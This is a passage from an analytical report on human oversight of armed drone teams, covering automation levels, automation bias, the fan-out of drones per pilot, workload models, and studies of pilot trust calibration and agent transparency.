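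Advice also disappointed in both studies, but for different reasons. In MAUVE, it gave people an extra problem to solve. At Florida Tech, it saved them little work, since they still had to examine the picture and select a label. Participants there rated it the least effective of the four levels, and several said they doubted themselves after the agent made a wrong suggestion.

Consent and veto clearly reduced workload at Florida Tech, but workload ratings in MAUVE didn't differ significantly between automation levels. The tasks could explain this difference. The Florida Tech agents found a soldier about every 12 seconds on average, so labelling was most of the job. MAUVE's participants had 19 attacks in half an hour and spent most of their effort on routes and schedules, which they still had to handle when firing was automatic.

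The Florida Tech result can't be carried over to weapons, because a participant who noticed a wrong label could change it before the mission ended, but an operator can't reverse a strike. A level of automation that works well for labeling might be unacceptable for firing, even if people make the same number of mistakes in both tasks.

In the early 2000s, Ruff and colleagues compared management by consent with management by exception. Neither experiment made that comparison, because MAUVE left out level 5 and the Florida Tech study left out level 6.

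### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is a tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence, or to dismiss that evidence when it appears. Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it seems to be working. Suppose a drone reports that a bus is a missile launcher. An operator who sees passengers on the camera and still approves the attack shows automation bias. An operator who never checks the camera because the drone has been right all day is complacent. The two overlap, since a complacent operator also fails to look for contrary evidence.

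Mitchell and colleagues attribute the wrongful strikes that occurred under automatic firing to complacency, and suggest that automation bias may have contributed. Participants willingly changed routes, which they saw as their own job, but seemed reluctant to interfere with firing, which they had left to the software.

This may be right, but the number of strikes can't show it. The manual group, which had no automatic firing to trust, made even more of these errors. A participant could also have missed the cancellation message, or read it and run out of time. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to record whether and when participants opened or looked at the message, and whether they then tried to stop the attack.

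Real operators have made similar errors. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the operators did not realise that the system had locked on to aircraft instead of enemy missiles. *There's no "I" in HAT*, by Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, uses the 2003 Patriot incident as an example of how too much trust in a weapon system can lead to deaths.

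More accurate software doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who rarely see a machine fail have less reason to check it and less practice at spotting its failures.

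A more accurate agent could leave the number of wrongful attacks unchanged if the operator checks its proposals less carefully. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent proposes 100 attacks, 10 of them wrong, and the operator catches six. Four wrongful attacks go ahead. An improved agent makes only five wrong proposals, but the operator has come to trust it and catches just one, so four wrongful attacks still go ahead. A large enough improvement in the agent would outweigh the loss of checking, but it would be a mistake to assume that the agent's accuracy and the operator's vigilance, measured separately, stay the same when they work together.

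The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a computer's advice even when following it would give better results. An operator who vetoes every attack would avoid complacency but make the drones useless. *What is Human in Judgment?* says neither problem has been tested enough with military AI decision aids. It also warns that officers may hand decisions to these aids to keep up with a faster battlefield, even when they know the aids introduce errors.

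Mitchell and colleagues wanted someone to repeat MAUVE with more highly trained operators, because practice could change the results considerably. It is unclear whether anyone has done so, or has run the same test with agents trained to fight by reinforcement learning. Such agents would change the operator's job, since a person can learn when a fixed rule will take effect but may not be able to predict what a learned policy will do.

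### How a good score can hide a grave error

MAUVE's scoring system shows how easily an average can conceal a wrongful strike. Operators lost 45 points for attacking a cancelled target, which a commander had ordered them to spare. Destroying a typical medium-priority target earned 45, so a correct attack offset a wrongful one. Operators also lost a point for each second a drone returned late, so a 45-second delay lost as many points as attacking a cancelled target.

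These points were converted to the scale from 0 to 1,000. A participant who attacked two cancelled targets but did everything else perfectly would have scored roughly 910, far above the average of 734 and much higher than someone who attacked nothing by mistake but missed a third of the targets. An air force that used this score to choose its automation could choose the version that made the worst mistakes.

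A larger penalty would help, but it wouldn't solve the problem. With a 500-point penalty, the ranking of the four levels would depend almost entirely on eight errors, and mostly on luck. It is better to report wrongful strikes separately, with the number of chances people had to make them, and let readers weigh them against speed and targets destroyed.

That requires far more trials. Three people at one level of MAUVE had about 15 chances between them to attack a cancelled target. Even if none of them had done so, the true error rate could still have been as high as 18%, using a 95% confidence limit and treating each chance as independent. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate, researchers would need about 2,300 chances at each level, or about 460 people with five chances each.

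Planting more cancellations in each session would reduce that number, but people would come to expect them. The Florida Tech study has a similar problem because its participants knew in advance that the agents were right only about 90% of the time.

Preventing the error may be easier than measuring it precisely. Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping a high level of automation for routine tasks and adding safeguards against critical errors. In MAUVE, for example, the message that cancelled an attack could also have locked the weapon for that target. But such a lock works only for mistakes that someone else has already noticed. If the drone mistakes a bus for a launcher and nobody sends a cancellation, the operator still has to check the target to catch the mistake.

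## How many aircraft can one person command?

A person can examine only one drone's target at a time, so each extra drone leaves less time for checking the others. How many drones one person can command depends on how long each drone can work alone and how much attention it needs afterwards. Researchers have expressed this as a simple formula, which is useful mainly for showing the assumptions behind claims such as "eight drones per pilot".

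### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can control at once. Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can work without help before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get the drone working properly again.

Suppose a drone can work alone for 120 seconds after each set of instructions, and giving the instructions takes 30 seconds. When the pilot finishes with the first drone, 120 seconds remain before it needs help again. In that time the pilot can instruct 120 / 30 = 4 others. Counting the first drone gives five:

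Fan-out = NT / IT + 1

*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) describes the result as a bound on the number of robots an operator can manage. With five drones, the pilot in the example has no spare time, and each drone has to request help at exactly the right moment.

Real drones don't always need the operator one at a time, so Mitchell and colleagues added two of their three wait times to the denominator: the time a drone spends in the queue (WQ) and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed its problem (WA).

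Fan-out = NT / (IT + WQ + WA) + 1

If a drone waits 10 seconds in the queue and goes unnoticed for another 20, the estimate falls from five drones to three: 120 / (30 + 10 + 20) + 1. The formula counts those 30 seconds of delay as if they used up the pilot's time. That is reasonable if the pilot spends them working out what a drone is doing, but the estimate is too low if the drone circles while the pilot does something useful.

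The queueing delay also depends on the number of drones, so a delay measured with three drones can't be reused for six. Standard queueing theory can estimate the delay for each number. The table assumes that neglect times and interaction times are exponentially distributed, with means of 120 and 30 seconds respectively, and that the pilot notices every request immediately.

| Drones | Average time in the queue | Fan-out with that delay included |
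|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 s | 3.7 |
| 4 | 24 s | 3.2 |
| 5 | 37 s | 2.8 |

Only three drones fit within their own estimate. With five, a drone waits longer for the pilot's help than the help itself takes, even though the pilot is idle about 20% of the time. This happens because requests come in bunches, and the pilot is idle between them.

### Where air combat breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that the operator has no other job, but a fighter pilot also has to fly. If flying takes 40% of the pilot's attention, 30 seconds of work on a drone takes 50 seconds, and the original estimate of five falls to 120 / 50 + 1 = 3.4, before adding any delays.

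It also assumes that drones need help at unrelated times. In an air battle, an enemy missile battery that switches on its radar can threaten every drone in the group. Neglect time then drops sharply for all of them at once. An average over the whole mission doesn't show the minute in which the pilot is overwhelmed, because it includes the quiet flight to the target.

The harm from waiting also depends on the drone's situation. A surveillance drone that waits half a minute photographs a road half a minute late, but a drone that a missile will reach in 20 seconds may not survive the same wait. If the enemy shoots it down, the operator also has one fewer drone to command.

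People can also do better than the formula predicts. In one of four experiments that Goodrich and colleagues report, 23 people each guided three simulated robots to goals that kept appearing around a map. The researchers predicted the results from earlier measurements of how performance changed with neglect and interaction. In the most complicated environment, people who had to steer at least two of the robots themselves finished faster than predicted. They had begun to spread the robots out, send whichever was nearest to a goal and ignore distant goals, instead of guiding each robot to its own goal in turn.

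Commanding groups changes the calculation even more. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes field exercises at US military training sites in which a single commander deployed more than 100 vehicles. The commander selected plays and made small adjustments instead of steering individual vehicles. This is consistent with the formula because the commander attended to plays rather than vehicles. If 100 vehicles work in four groups, the formula counts four units for the pilot to manage. But the result doesn't apply to four or more armed jets that each find a different target, because someone has to judge each target separately.

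### Nine pilots with three drones each

The Autonomy for Air Combat Missions (ATACM) study tested the arrangement directly in a simulator. The US Air Force reported the study in 2017, and *Reshaping Airpower* (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020) describes the trials.

After training and practice, nine experienced former military pilots each flew a simulated fighter while commanding three drones. Each pilot flew four air-to-air engagements, each against four enemy aircraft. A friendly bomber was due to arrive after ten minutes, and any enemy still flying by then could attack it. An engagement ended early if the enemy killed the pilot or destroyed all three drones, or if the pilot's side destroyed all four enemy aircraft.

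The pilots' orders ranged from narrow commands, such as turning left or flying at a given altitude, to broad ones, such as flying in formation or attacking a target. An agent coordinated the three drones, and scripts carried out the simpler responses, so the pilots weren't commanding aircraft that had learned to fight through reinforcement learning.

Andrews and colleagues used video of these flights to build a model of the pilot. They timed each task and counted how often it succeeded, then entered the results into IMPRINT, a program that simulates a person working through a network of tasks. The simulated pilot flies the aircraft, manages the drones, fights and listens to the radio at the same time. Each task has a workload rating that adds up its demands on sight, hearing, thought and movement. The program sums the ratings of whatever the pilot is doing at that moment, and a total above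 60 means more work than a person can do effectively.

The ratings suggest that deciding whether to override a drone burdens the pilot more than giving it an order. The override decision scores 11.2, while giving a broad order scores 6.6 and giving a narrow one 7.3. Since the breadth of a single order makes little difference, broad orders save work mainly if the pilot gives fewer of them and seldom has to reconsider what a drone has done in response.

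The researchers ran the model 1,000 times with the three drones and 1,000 times with the pilot alone. They averaged workload over 30 of the runs.

| Result in the model | Pilot with three drones | Pilot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft surviving, out of 4 | 1.58 | 3.78 |
| Runs in which all four enemies died | 18.4% | 0% |
| Average workload | 42.34 | 33.83 |
| Highest workload in a typical run | 61 | 47 |

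In the run Andrews and colleagues describe, workload with drones passed 60 only twice, briefly, each time when a radio message arrived while the pilot was already busy. At the peak, the pilot was scanning the surroundings, checking whether a target had been hit, navigating and listening to the radio. The radio accounts for 6.6 of the 61 points, so without it the workload would have been about 54. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the drones are probably worth the extra work, but that someone or something else may have to take over part of the communication.

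### How much the ATACM model can prove

The comparison of enemy losses is weak evidence about delegation because one side has four aircraft and the other has one. The larger team would be expected to win more often even if the pilot managed it badly, and Andrews and colleagues say they expected the difference for this reason. Researchers could learn more about the pilot's contribution by comparing three drones with three more crewed fighters, or with three drones that need more supervision.

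Andrews and colleagues also created the solo-pilot version by removing the drones from the model, rather than basing it on solo flights. All the ATACM engagements they describe included three drones.

Even with the drones, at least one enemy survived in more than four out of five runs, so a manageable average workload isn't evidence that one pilot and three drones could do this job. The pilot may have had spare capacity because the team was losing, or because the drones were waiting for orders that the pilot was slow to give. The published averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

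A thousand runs can also make the result look more certain than it is. A rate of 18.4% over 1,000 independent trials has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The pilots flew only 36 engagements, and the same rate over 36 trials has a margin of about 13 points, even before accounting for there being only nine pilots. Running the model more often reduces its chance variation but adds no information about pilots.

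The researchers checked the model's mission results and timings against the real trials. That check is useful, but it doesn't confirm the workload figures, which come from ratings assigned to each task. The peak workload was one point over the limit, so slightly lower ratings would have kept it within the limit.

Several of the simplifications make the pilot's job look easier. The model leaves out some routine scanning of instruments and airspace, the physical strain of hard turns, and unexpected events. Andrews and colleagues say that including the missing scans and physical strain would probably have raised the workload. The model also gives every pilot the same ability and has them all send the drones ahead before joining the fight. All four targets in the scenario are enemies, so it does not test whether a busy pilot would attack the wrong aircraft.

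### When the commanders are simulated too

The IMPRINT runs are constructive simulations, because even the pilot is software. Other studies simulate a whole chain of command. Nissen and Place (2014), in *Computational Experimentation to Understand C2 for Teams of Autonomous Systems and People*, built one for crewed and uncrewed aircraft that fly surveillance missions from ships. ("C2" is short for command and control.)

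Each simulated person has an in-tray of tasks and messages. How quickly they clear it depends on whether they have the right skills, how much work is waiting and how often they are interrupted. A person who finds an error or lacks information refers the problem to a supervisor, who also has an in-tray. Delays can therefore spread through the organisation without anyone programming them individually.

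Nissen and Place combined six degrees of autonomy, from crewed aircraft to drones that match or outperform them, with four degrees of dependence between aircraft. They modelled all 24 combinations and measured outcomes including mission length, repeated work, waiting time, cost, risk and the largest backlog. A navy couldn't afford to try all 24 at sea, and the two highest degrees of autonomy described drones that didn't yet exist in 2014.

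The drawback of these computer experiments is that researchers have to specify how the people behave rather than observe it. Nissen and Place recognise that the results transfer less reliably to the real world than those of laboratory or field studies. They recommend running hundreds or thousands of conditions on a computer, testing a few promising ones in the laboratory, and then testing one or two in the field. Earlier researchers had checked the modelling software against many real organisations, but Nissen and Place were putting it to a new use by modelling teams of people and autonomous aircraft.

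Calibrating these models on real people can make them much more useful. If researchers time operators with two drones and with four, they can use a model to reasonably estimate performance with three, or to see how a longer mission would affect the backlog. An estimate for eight is riskier because people may change their method when the work becomes too much, as Goodrich and colleagues' participants did when they switched from handling robots one at a time to defending zones. A model calibrated only on the first method could not have predicted that switch.

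In MAUVE, the real operators became preoccupied with requesting delays when the software gave them scheduling advice, but a simulated operator programmed to use the advice sensibly would have improved with it. Researchers need to study people to discover such a habit. They can then add it to a model and estimate how much it harms performance with six drones.

### Automation that changes during the mission

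A drone may need little help from its pilot on the way to a target but a lot once combat starts, when the pilot may also need more help. One response is to change the level of automation during the flight. This is called adjustable automation if the pilot makes the change, and adaptive automation if the system makes it without waiting for the pilot.

Goodrich and colleagues compared versions of both in a game of tag. Eleven people each managed three simulated robots that had to catch three others. They were sometimes called away to play Tetris, and could neither watch nor command the robots while they played. In the adaptive versions, a robot could free itself when stuck and follow an opponent it came across while wandering. The researchers measured how often at least one robot was close to an opponent. Of the three versions with adaptive behaviour, two did best, and steering by hand did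 worst. But catching an opponent took two robots, and the researchers found that robots that performed well individually didn't necessarily make a good team.

An alarm may sometimes be enough. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. They were slower to notice that the robot had stopped when it followed waypoints by itself than when they steered it. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference without giving the robot any new authority. The researchers caution, however, that false alarms, like unnecessary changes of automation, can cancel the benefit.

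British researchers worked out a more elaborate scheme for fighter pilots in the Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, presented it at a NATO symposium in April 2002. Their system for pilot authorisation and control of tasks, or PACT, has six levels:

| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
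| 0, commanded | Nothing | Has full authority |
| 1, at call | Advises when asked | Has full authority |
| 2, advisory | Advises | Accepts the advice |
| 3, in support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Accepts the advice and authorises the action |
| 4, direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Can revoke it |
| 5, automatic | Acts alone | Can interrupt |

Before the flight, the pilot makes a "contract" with the automation for each task. The contract sets the normal level of automation, the other levels allowed and the events that trigger a change. In one example, the aircraft releases chaff (strips that confuse enemy radar) automatically at level 5. If less than 30% of the chaff remains, the level can drop only to 4, 2 or 0.

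Three programs would supply the triggers. One monitors the aircraft and its surroundings, another estimates the pilot's state from behaviour and signals such as heart rate and brain activity, and the third compares both with the mission plan. If a pilot became too disoriented to recover, the contract would move flight control, collision avoidance, defences and replanning to level 4.

That change from level 3 (management by consent) to level 4 (management by exception) is awkward because the system would start acting without approval just when the pilot is least able to stop it. This is sensible for collision avoidance, since an unnecessary climb wastes a few seconds and a missed one can kill the pilot. In an attack, however, acting wrongly is worse than waiting, because waiting may lose a target but firing at the wrong one is irreversible. The contracts can make certain levels unavailable,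 so a pilot could limit weapon release to level 3 or below and let everything else adapt.

Detecting the right moment is difficult too. In the most dangerous kind of disorientation, the pilot doesn't know anything is wrong, and Taylor and colleagues expect the pilot to show only weak signs of it. Heart rate and brain activity may look relaxed while the aircraft descends towards a hill, so the alarm would have to come from the aircraft's own data. A pilot who has forgotten a drone could also show few signs, since people don't feel overloaded by a problem they haven't noticed.

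The project showed that the parts could work together in a demanding simulated scenario with a sudden threat. Taylor and colleagues supported the extension to disorientation with analysis and a walkthrough of a mission storyboard. This shows that the scheme is coherent, but not that pilots would perform better with it. They also report that pilots were wary of systems that override them and preferred help that keeps them in control wherever possible.

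An associate agent goes beyond switching levels by following what the crew is doing and choosing when and how to help. Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich designed one for military helicopter crews who also command drones. It is meant to help in steps, first pointing the crew to the most urgent task, then simplifying it, and taking it over only if the crew still can't cope. For example, if a crew busy with a landing misses a drone's report of a blocked route, the associate could first highlight the report, then offer one alternative route for approval, and finally reroute the drone itself. The early steps add information to a cockpit that may already contain too much, so a badly timed hint could make it harder for the crew to cope.

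At the same university, Gangl, Lettl and Schulte (2013) described a concept for fighters in *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs Using On-Board Cognitive Agents for Coordination*. Agents aboard the combat drones coordinate with one another so that one pilot can manage several drones. The university later replaced this kind of arrangement with a single planner agent, after pilots lost situation awareness. Paul and colleagues have not yet tested whether STAR-SKY's full agent can avoid the same problem.

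### From three drones to eight, and a warning

Estimates of how many aircraft one person can command vary because the jobs differ. In 2007, Cummings and others estimated that one operator could control four or five vehicles, or up to 12 under supervisory control, provided that automation handled routine navigation and movement. The NATO research group HFM-170 later brought together demonstrations from several member countries of people supervising more than one uncrewed vehicle. These can help countries compare interfaces, but their vehicle counts can't be averaged into a recommended number, because a person who watches four slow surveillance drones from a desk has a different job from a pilot who leads four jets into a fight.

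Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that proposed ratios for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. He adds that it isn't entirely clear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. The Air Force's fleet plan assumed only two per fighter.

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a simulation and training conference that operators already face an overwhelming mental load. Once the service connects the drones and their sensors, he said, "we risk drowning people in the data". He wanted to make pilots' decisions simple and intuitive, and for the Air Force to make its mistakes in simulators before risking lives.

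Cropsey offered no measurements to show that three drones are too many or that two are safe. But his service has already ordered the aircraft, and he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this difficulty. His warning also concerns a part of the problem that agents won't solve by flying better. An agent that needs fewer instructions increases neglect time, but if its sensors send the pilot more to read, the awareness delay can grow too. The ATACM model is consistent with this, since its peaks came from incoming radio messages and not from giving orders.

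The fan-out formula shows how much independence the larger ratios require. If each interaction needs 30 seconds of attention and the pilot can spend half the time on the drones, each interaction takes a minute. Three drones must then each work alone for two minutes between interactions, and eight must each do so for seven minutes, which is most of a ten-minute fight like ATACM's.

Attack approvals make this harder because the pilot can't postpone them for seven minutes. If each drone proposes two attacks during the fight and a proper check takes 20 seconds, three drones require two minutes of checking. Eight drones require five minutes and 20 seconds, which is more than the half of the fight this pilot has for the drones, even without any other orders. The pilot could fit in all 16 checks by spending five seconds on each, and the log would still record 16 approvals.

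## Do pilots trust the agents when they should?

A log of 16 approved attacks shows that a pilot relied on the drones, but not whether the pilot trusted them or should have approved the attacks. A pilot can report high trust in an agent and rely on it heavily, but trust it in the wrong cases. Trust calibration is how well the pilot's trust matches the agent's reliability in a given case.

### Accepting more proposals can mean deciding worse

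Suppose an agent proposes 100 attacks, 80 right and 20 wrong. Pilot A accepts 95% of the right proposals and 85% of the wrong ones. Pilot B accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. A pilot decides correctly by accepting a right proposal or rejecting a wrong one.

| Out of 100 proposals | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted (of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong proposals rejected (of 20) | 3 | 14 |
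| Correct decisions | 79 | 86 |

Pilot A accepts 93 proposals and pilot B accepts 78, so A relies on the agent more and may well report more trust. But A would have made slightly more correct decisions, 80, by accepting every proposal unread, because A rejected four good proposals and only three bad ones.

B does well because B is much less likely to accept a wrong proposal than a right one. B's acceptance rate of 78% is also close to the agent's reliability of 80%, but a pilot who accepted 78 of the 100 proposals at random would decide correctly only about 67% of the time.

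Which pilot is better also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A approves 17 wrong attacks and rejects 4 right ones, while B approves 6 and rejects 8. A is better only if rejecting a right attack is more than 2.75 times as bad as approving a wrong one. That might be true when shooting down incoming missiles, but it would be hard to defend when striking a vehicle that could be a bus.

In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022), Glenn Taylor of SoarTech, a company that studied pilots' trust for DARPA, defines over-trust and under-trust by comparing the agent's ability with the pilot's. A pilot over-trusts an agent by believing it is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse, and under-trusts it by believing it is worse when it is actually better.

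Applying this definition requires knowing how reliable the agent is in different situations, not just on average. Suppose three quarters of the targets are in open country, where the agent is right 95% of the time, and the rest are in towns, where it is right 35% of the time, so that it is right 80% of the time overall. A pilot who is right 70% of the time everywhere should leave the open-country targets to the agent and judge the ones in towns personally, which would make about 89% of the decisions correct. A pilot who knows only the average would leave the targets in towns to the agent too.

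How much pilots say they trust an agent may not predict how much they use it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty military aviators on a computer task with four parts, including tracking and resource management. The aviators could hand any part to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Their general attitude to automation predicted the trust they reported after each trial, but neither predicted how much they used the automation. They switched it on unprompted more often for the parts that kept changing, and followed its prompts more often when their workload was high.

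With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link, because a simple correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. It still gives good reason not to use a questionnaire in place of the log. More use of the automation was associated with better scores, by about one point for each extra 10% of the time it was on, but not with lower reported workload.

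### Showing what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

If pilots misjudge an agent because they can't see how it reached a proposal, a better display might help. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory set out what such a display should contain in their situation awareness-based agent transparency model, usually shortened to SAT. The model has three levels, illustrated here with a drone that a pilot has sent to look for a missile launcher:

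| SAT level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing and intends to do | "Flying to the northern bridge to photograph it." |
| 2 | Why | "A radar signal came from there four minutes ago." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "Arrival at 13:52. 60% chance the launcher is still there." |

In the third level of transparency, the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems includes predicted consequences, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty about the forecast. Transparency levels are different from levels of automation, because a drone can explain itself fully and still fire without asking for approval.

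The best-known test is *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants commanded a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, an agent offered a preferred plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

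A participant who always followed the agent would have been right in 15 of the 24 missions, or 62.5%. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. Earlier studies had found that transparency improved performance and calibration but also increased workload and slowed responses.

The better performance suggests that participants became better at telling good plans from bad. The rise in trust alone does not show this, because the agent was wrong equally often at every level, and a participant who simply trusted it more would have accepted more bad plans along with the good ones.

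The type of error probably helped the participants. If an agent shows that it chose a boat because the boat was fastest, a participant who knows that the commander wants a quiet approach can spot what the agent left out. An explanation is less useful when the agent misreads its sensors, because a drone that has mistaken a bus for a launcher will still display sensible reasons for attacking a launcher.

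Later work by the same research community mostly agreed. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2017) reports that transparency improved performance and trust calibration in two settings, one with infantry and a ground robot and the other with a team of mixed vehicles. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that trust did not rise further when the display also showed uncertainty. That could be the right response, since seeing the uncertainty gives people a reason to be careful. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a similar interface, showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, even though people performed better and relied more on key parts of it.

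*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, found a very different result with 24 Army aviators. They handled several jobs at once in the same kind of four-part task that Ranes and colleagues used, and automation took over parts of it according to a model of the aviator's workload. In half the sessions, a display showed what the automation was doing and why. Handovers to the automation were either voluntary or forced.

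The transparent display significantly increased workload, and aviators understood and anticipated the situation better without it. It did not significantly change their trust (p = 0.098). Voluntary handovers made more difference. With them, aviators matched their reliance to the situation better and spent less time watching tasks the automation was already doing. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handovers, with explanations hidden unless the aviator asks for them or a particular phase of flight requires them.

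This is not a direct failure to replicate Mercado and colleagues, because the tasks differed. Their participants had to choose between two plans, so the agent's reasons were relevant to their decision. Vogl's aviators had to keep four tasks going, so an explanation of one added reading while the other three needed attention. A pilot leading drones into a fight does both kinds of work. Together, the results favour showing reasons when a drone requests approval and keeping them out of the way while it flies to its next position. No published experiment appears to have tested that combination with combat pilots and learned agents.

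### How DARPA measured trust in a dogfight

DARPA made trust a central aim of Air Combat Evolution, the programme that included the AlphaDogfight Trials. When the programme began, Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) described it as a test of how well pilots and AI trust each other in air combat. The pilot would manage the wider battle from the cockpit while an agent flew the dogfight.

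Much of the flying took place in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Air Force test pilots made many flights in these jets while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses. *Automating Flight Control*, a trade article, explains that the agent generated control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. The test pilot could therefore feel real turns, and the safety pilot could refuse a dangerous one.

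*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) described measuring a pilot's trust in an agent by dividing the pilot's attention. The pilot performs a mission commander's task during a semi-automated dogfight while a helmet-mounted eye tracker records where the pilot looks. A pilot who trusts the agent should look at it less and get more of the other task done. Javorsek also suggested counting flight hours per disengagement, similar to counting the miles self-driving cars cover between human takeovers.

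The clearest published result is in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022). In an experiment with nine short combat scenarios in live flight, nine evaluation pilots managed a mission while monitoring an agent that controlled their aircraft. The researchers identified three possible signs of trust they could compute in flight: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's workload. They compared these with traditional questionnaires.

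Highland and colleagues left to future work the question of whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. Their experiment therefore supports a way of measuring trust, but it doesn't show whether pilots trust a dogfighting agent when they should.

Hours per disengagement doesn't measure whether pilots take over at the right times. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 10 fights out of 100. One pilot takes over in those 10. Another takes over in 10 safe fights and doesn't intervene in the dangerous ones. Both have the same number of hours per disengagement, and a pilot who never takes over has a better figure than either. Researchers could distinguish these pilots by rerunning each fight in a simulator from the moment of takeover with the agent still in control, and by checking the other fights for moments when the pilot should have taken over.

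Physiological measures are just as hard to interpret. A pilot's heart rate can rise because of a hard turn, the enemy's position or worry about the agent. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their study because those suited to flight reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a University of Iowa thesis, Thompson (2022) set out to identify which features of a fight, such as the distance between the aircraft, drive the pilot's workload. Researchers need to know that before they can treat a change in workload as a change in trust.

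SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* says the team measured and modelled pilots' trust, and that the next step was to compare that trust with what the agent could do. Taylor describes the displays the company tried in a virtual-reality cockpit. One showed whether the agent judged the aircraft to be on the attack, neutral or on the defensive. Another gave its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a third warned of upcoming hard turns.

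Pilots found the attack-or-defence indicator useful, and some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate, and the turn warning wasn't fully working when the pilots tried it. The agents revised their assessments several times a second, too fast for a person to follow, so the display had to slow the changes down. Taylor adds that a badly designed display could damage trust in a good agent, and that calibrating trust sometimes means telling the pilot to trust the agent less.

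*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by DARPA's programme, tested an aid that helps pilots divide their attention. Pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while a simulated agent was supposedly in control. With the aid, they performed the tasks better, trusted the agent more and had a lower cognitive workload. These results are encouraging evidence about attention, but they don't show that pilots became better at noticing when the agent needed to be stopped.

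DARPA also held a "Trust Capstone" in simulators in late January 2023 to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned, and planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. It does not appear to have published results from the Capstone or any data on pilots' trust from the X-62A. No public result from the programme shows how often pilots stopped an agent that was about to make a serious mistake and how often they stopped one that was doing well, the two rates needed in the example of pilots A and B.

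In 2023, the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which is described in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). As part of that effort, an Army laboratory is responsible for developing standard tests of calibrated trust for AI-enabled armaments.

### Pilots directing drones that give bad advice

An experiment with simulated CCA comes closer to the right design. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 14 people with military flying backgrounds and 14 novices directed four drones from an F-16 simulator. In each of four missions, they had to decide whether each of five radar tracks was a real air defence or a decoy. A tablet showed a confidence score that each track was real, based on the drones' combined sensor data, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation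 to attack.

The researchers made the scores accurate for some tracks and misleading for others. Participants could check a score by opening the data from individual drones. They could rate their trust on a five-point scale at any time, and the scale blinked if they hadn't used it for 45 seconds. After they destroyed a target or dismissed it as a decoy, they saw a message showing whether they had been right. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the running trust score helps diagnose how people respond to recommendations. Hartzler and Scielzo had earlier used it in a simulated search and rescue with drones.

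In the published schedule, two of the four missions added a second task, keeping clear of fishing boats that turned hostile. The scores were accurate for 7 of the 10 tracks in those two missions but for only 2 of 10 in the others, so any comparison of busy and quiet missions also compares good advice with bad. Over all four missions the scores were accurate for only 9 of 20 tracks, so participants who learned to distrust them were right to. The simulator's metal shell also caused heavy data loss from the wrist sensors, leaving heart-rate variability as the main physiological measure.

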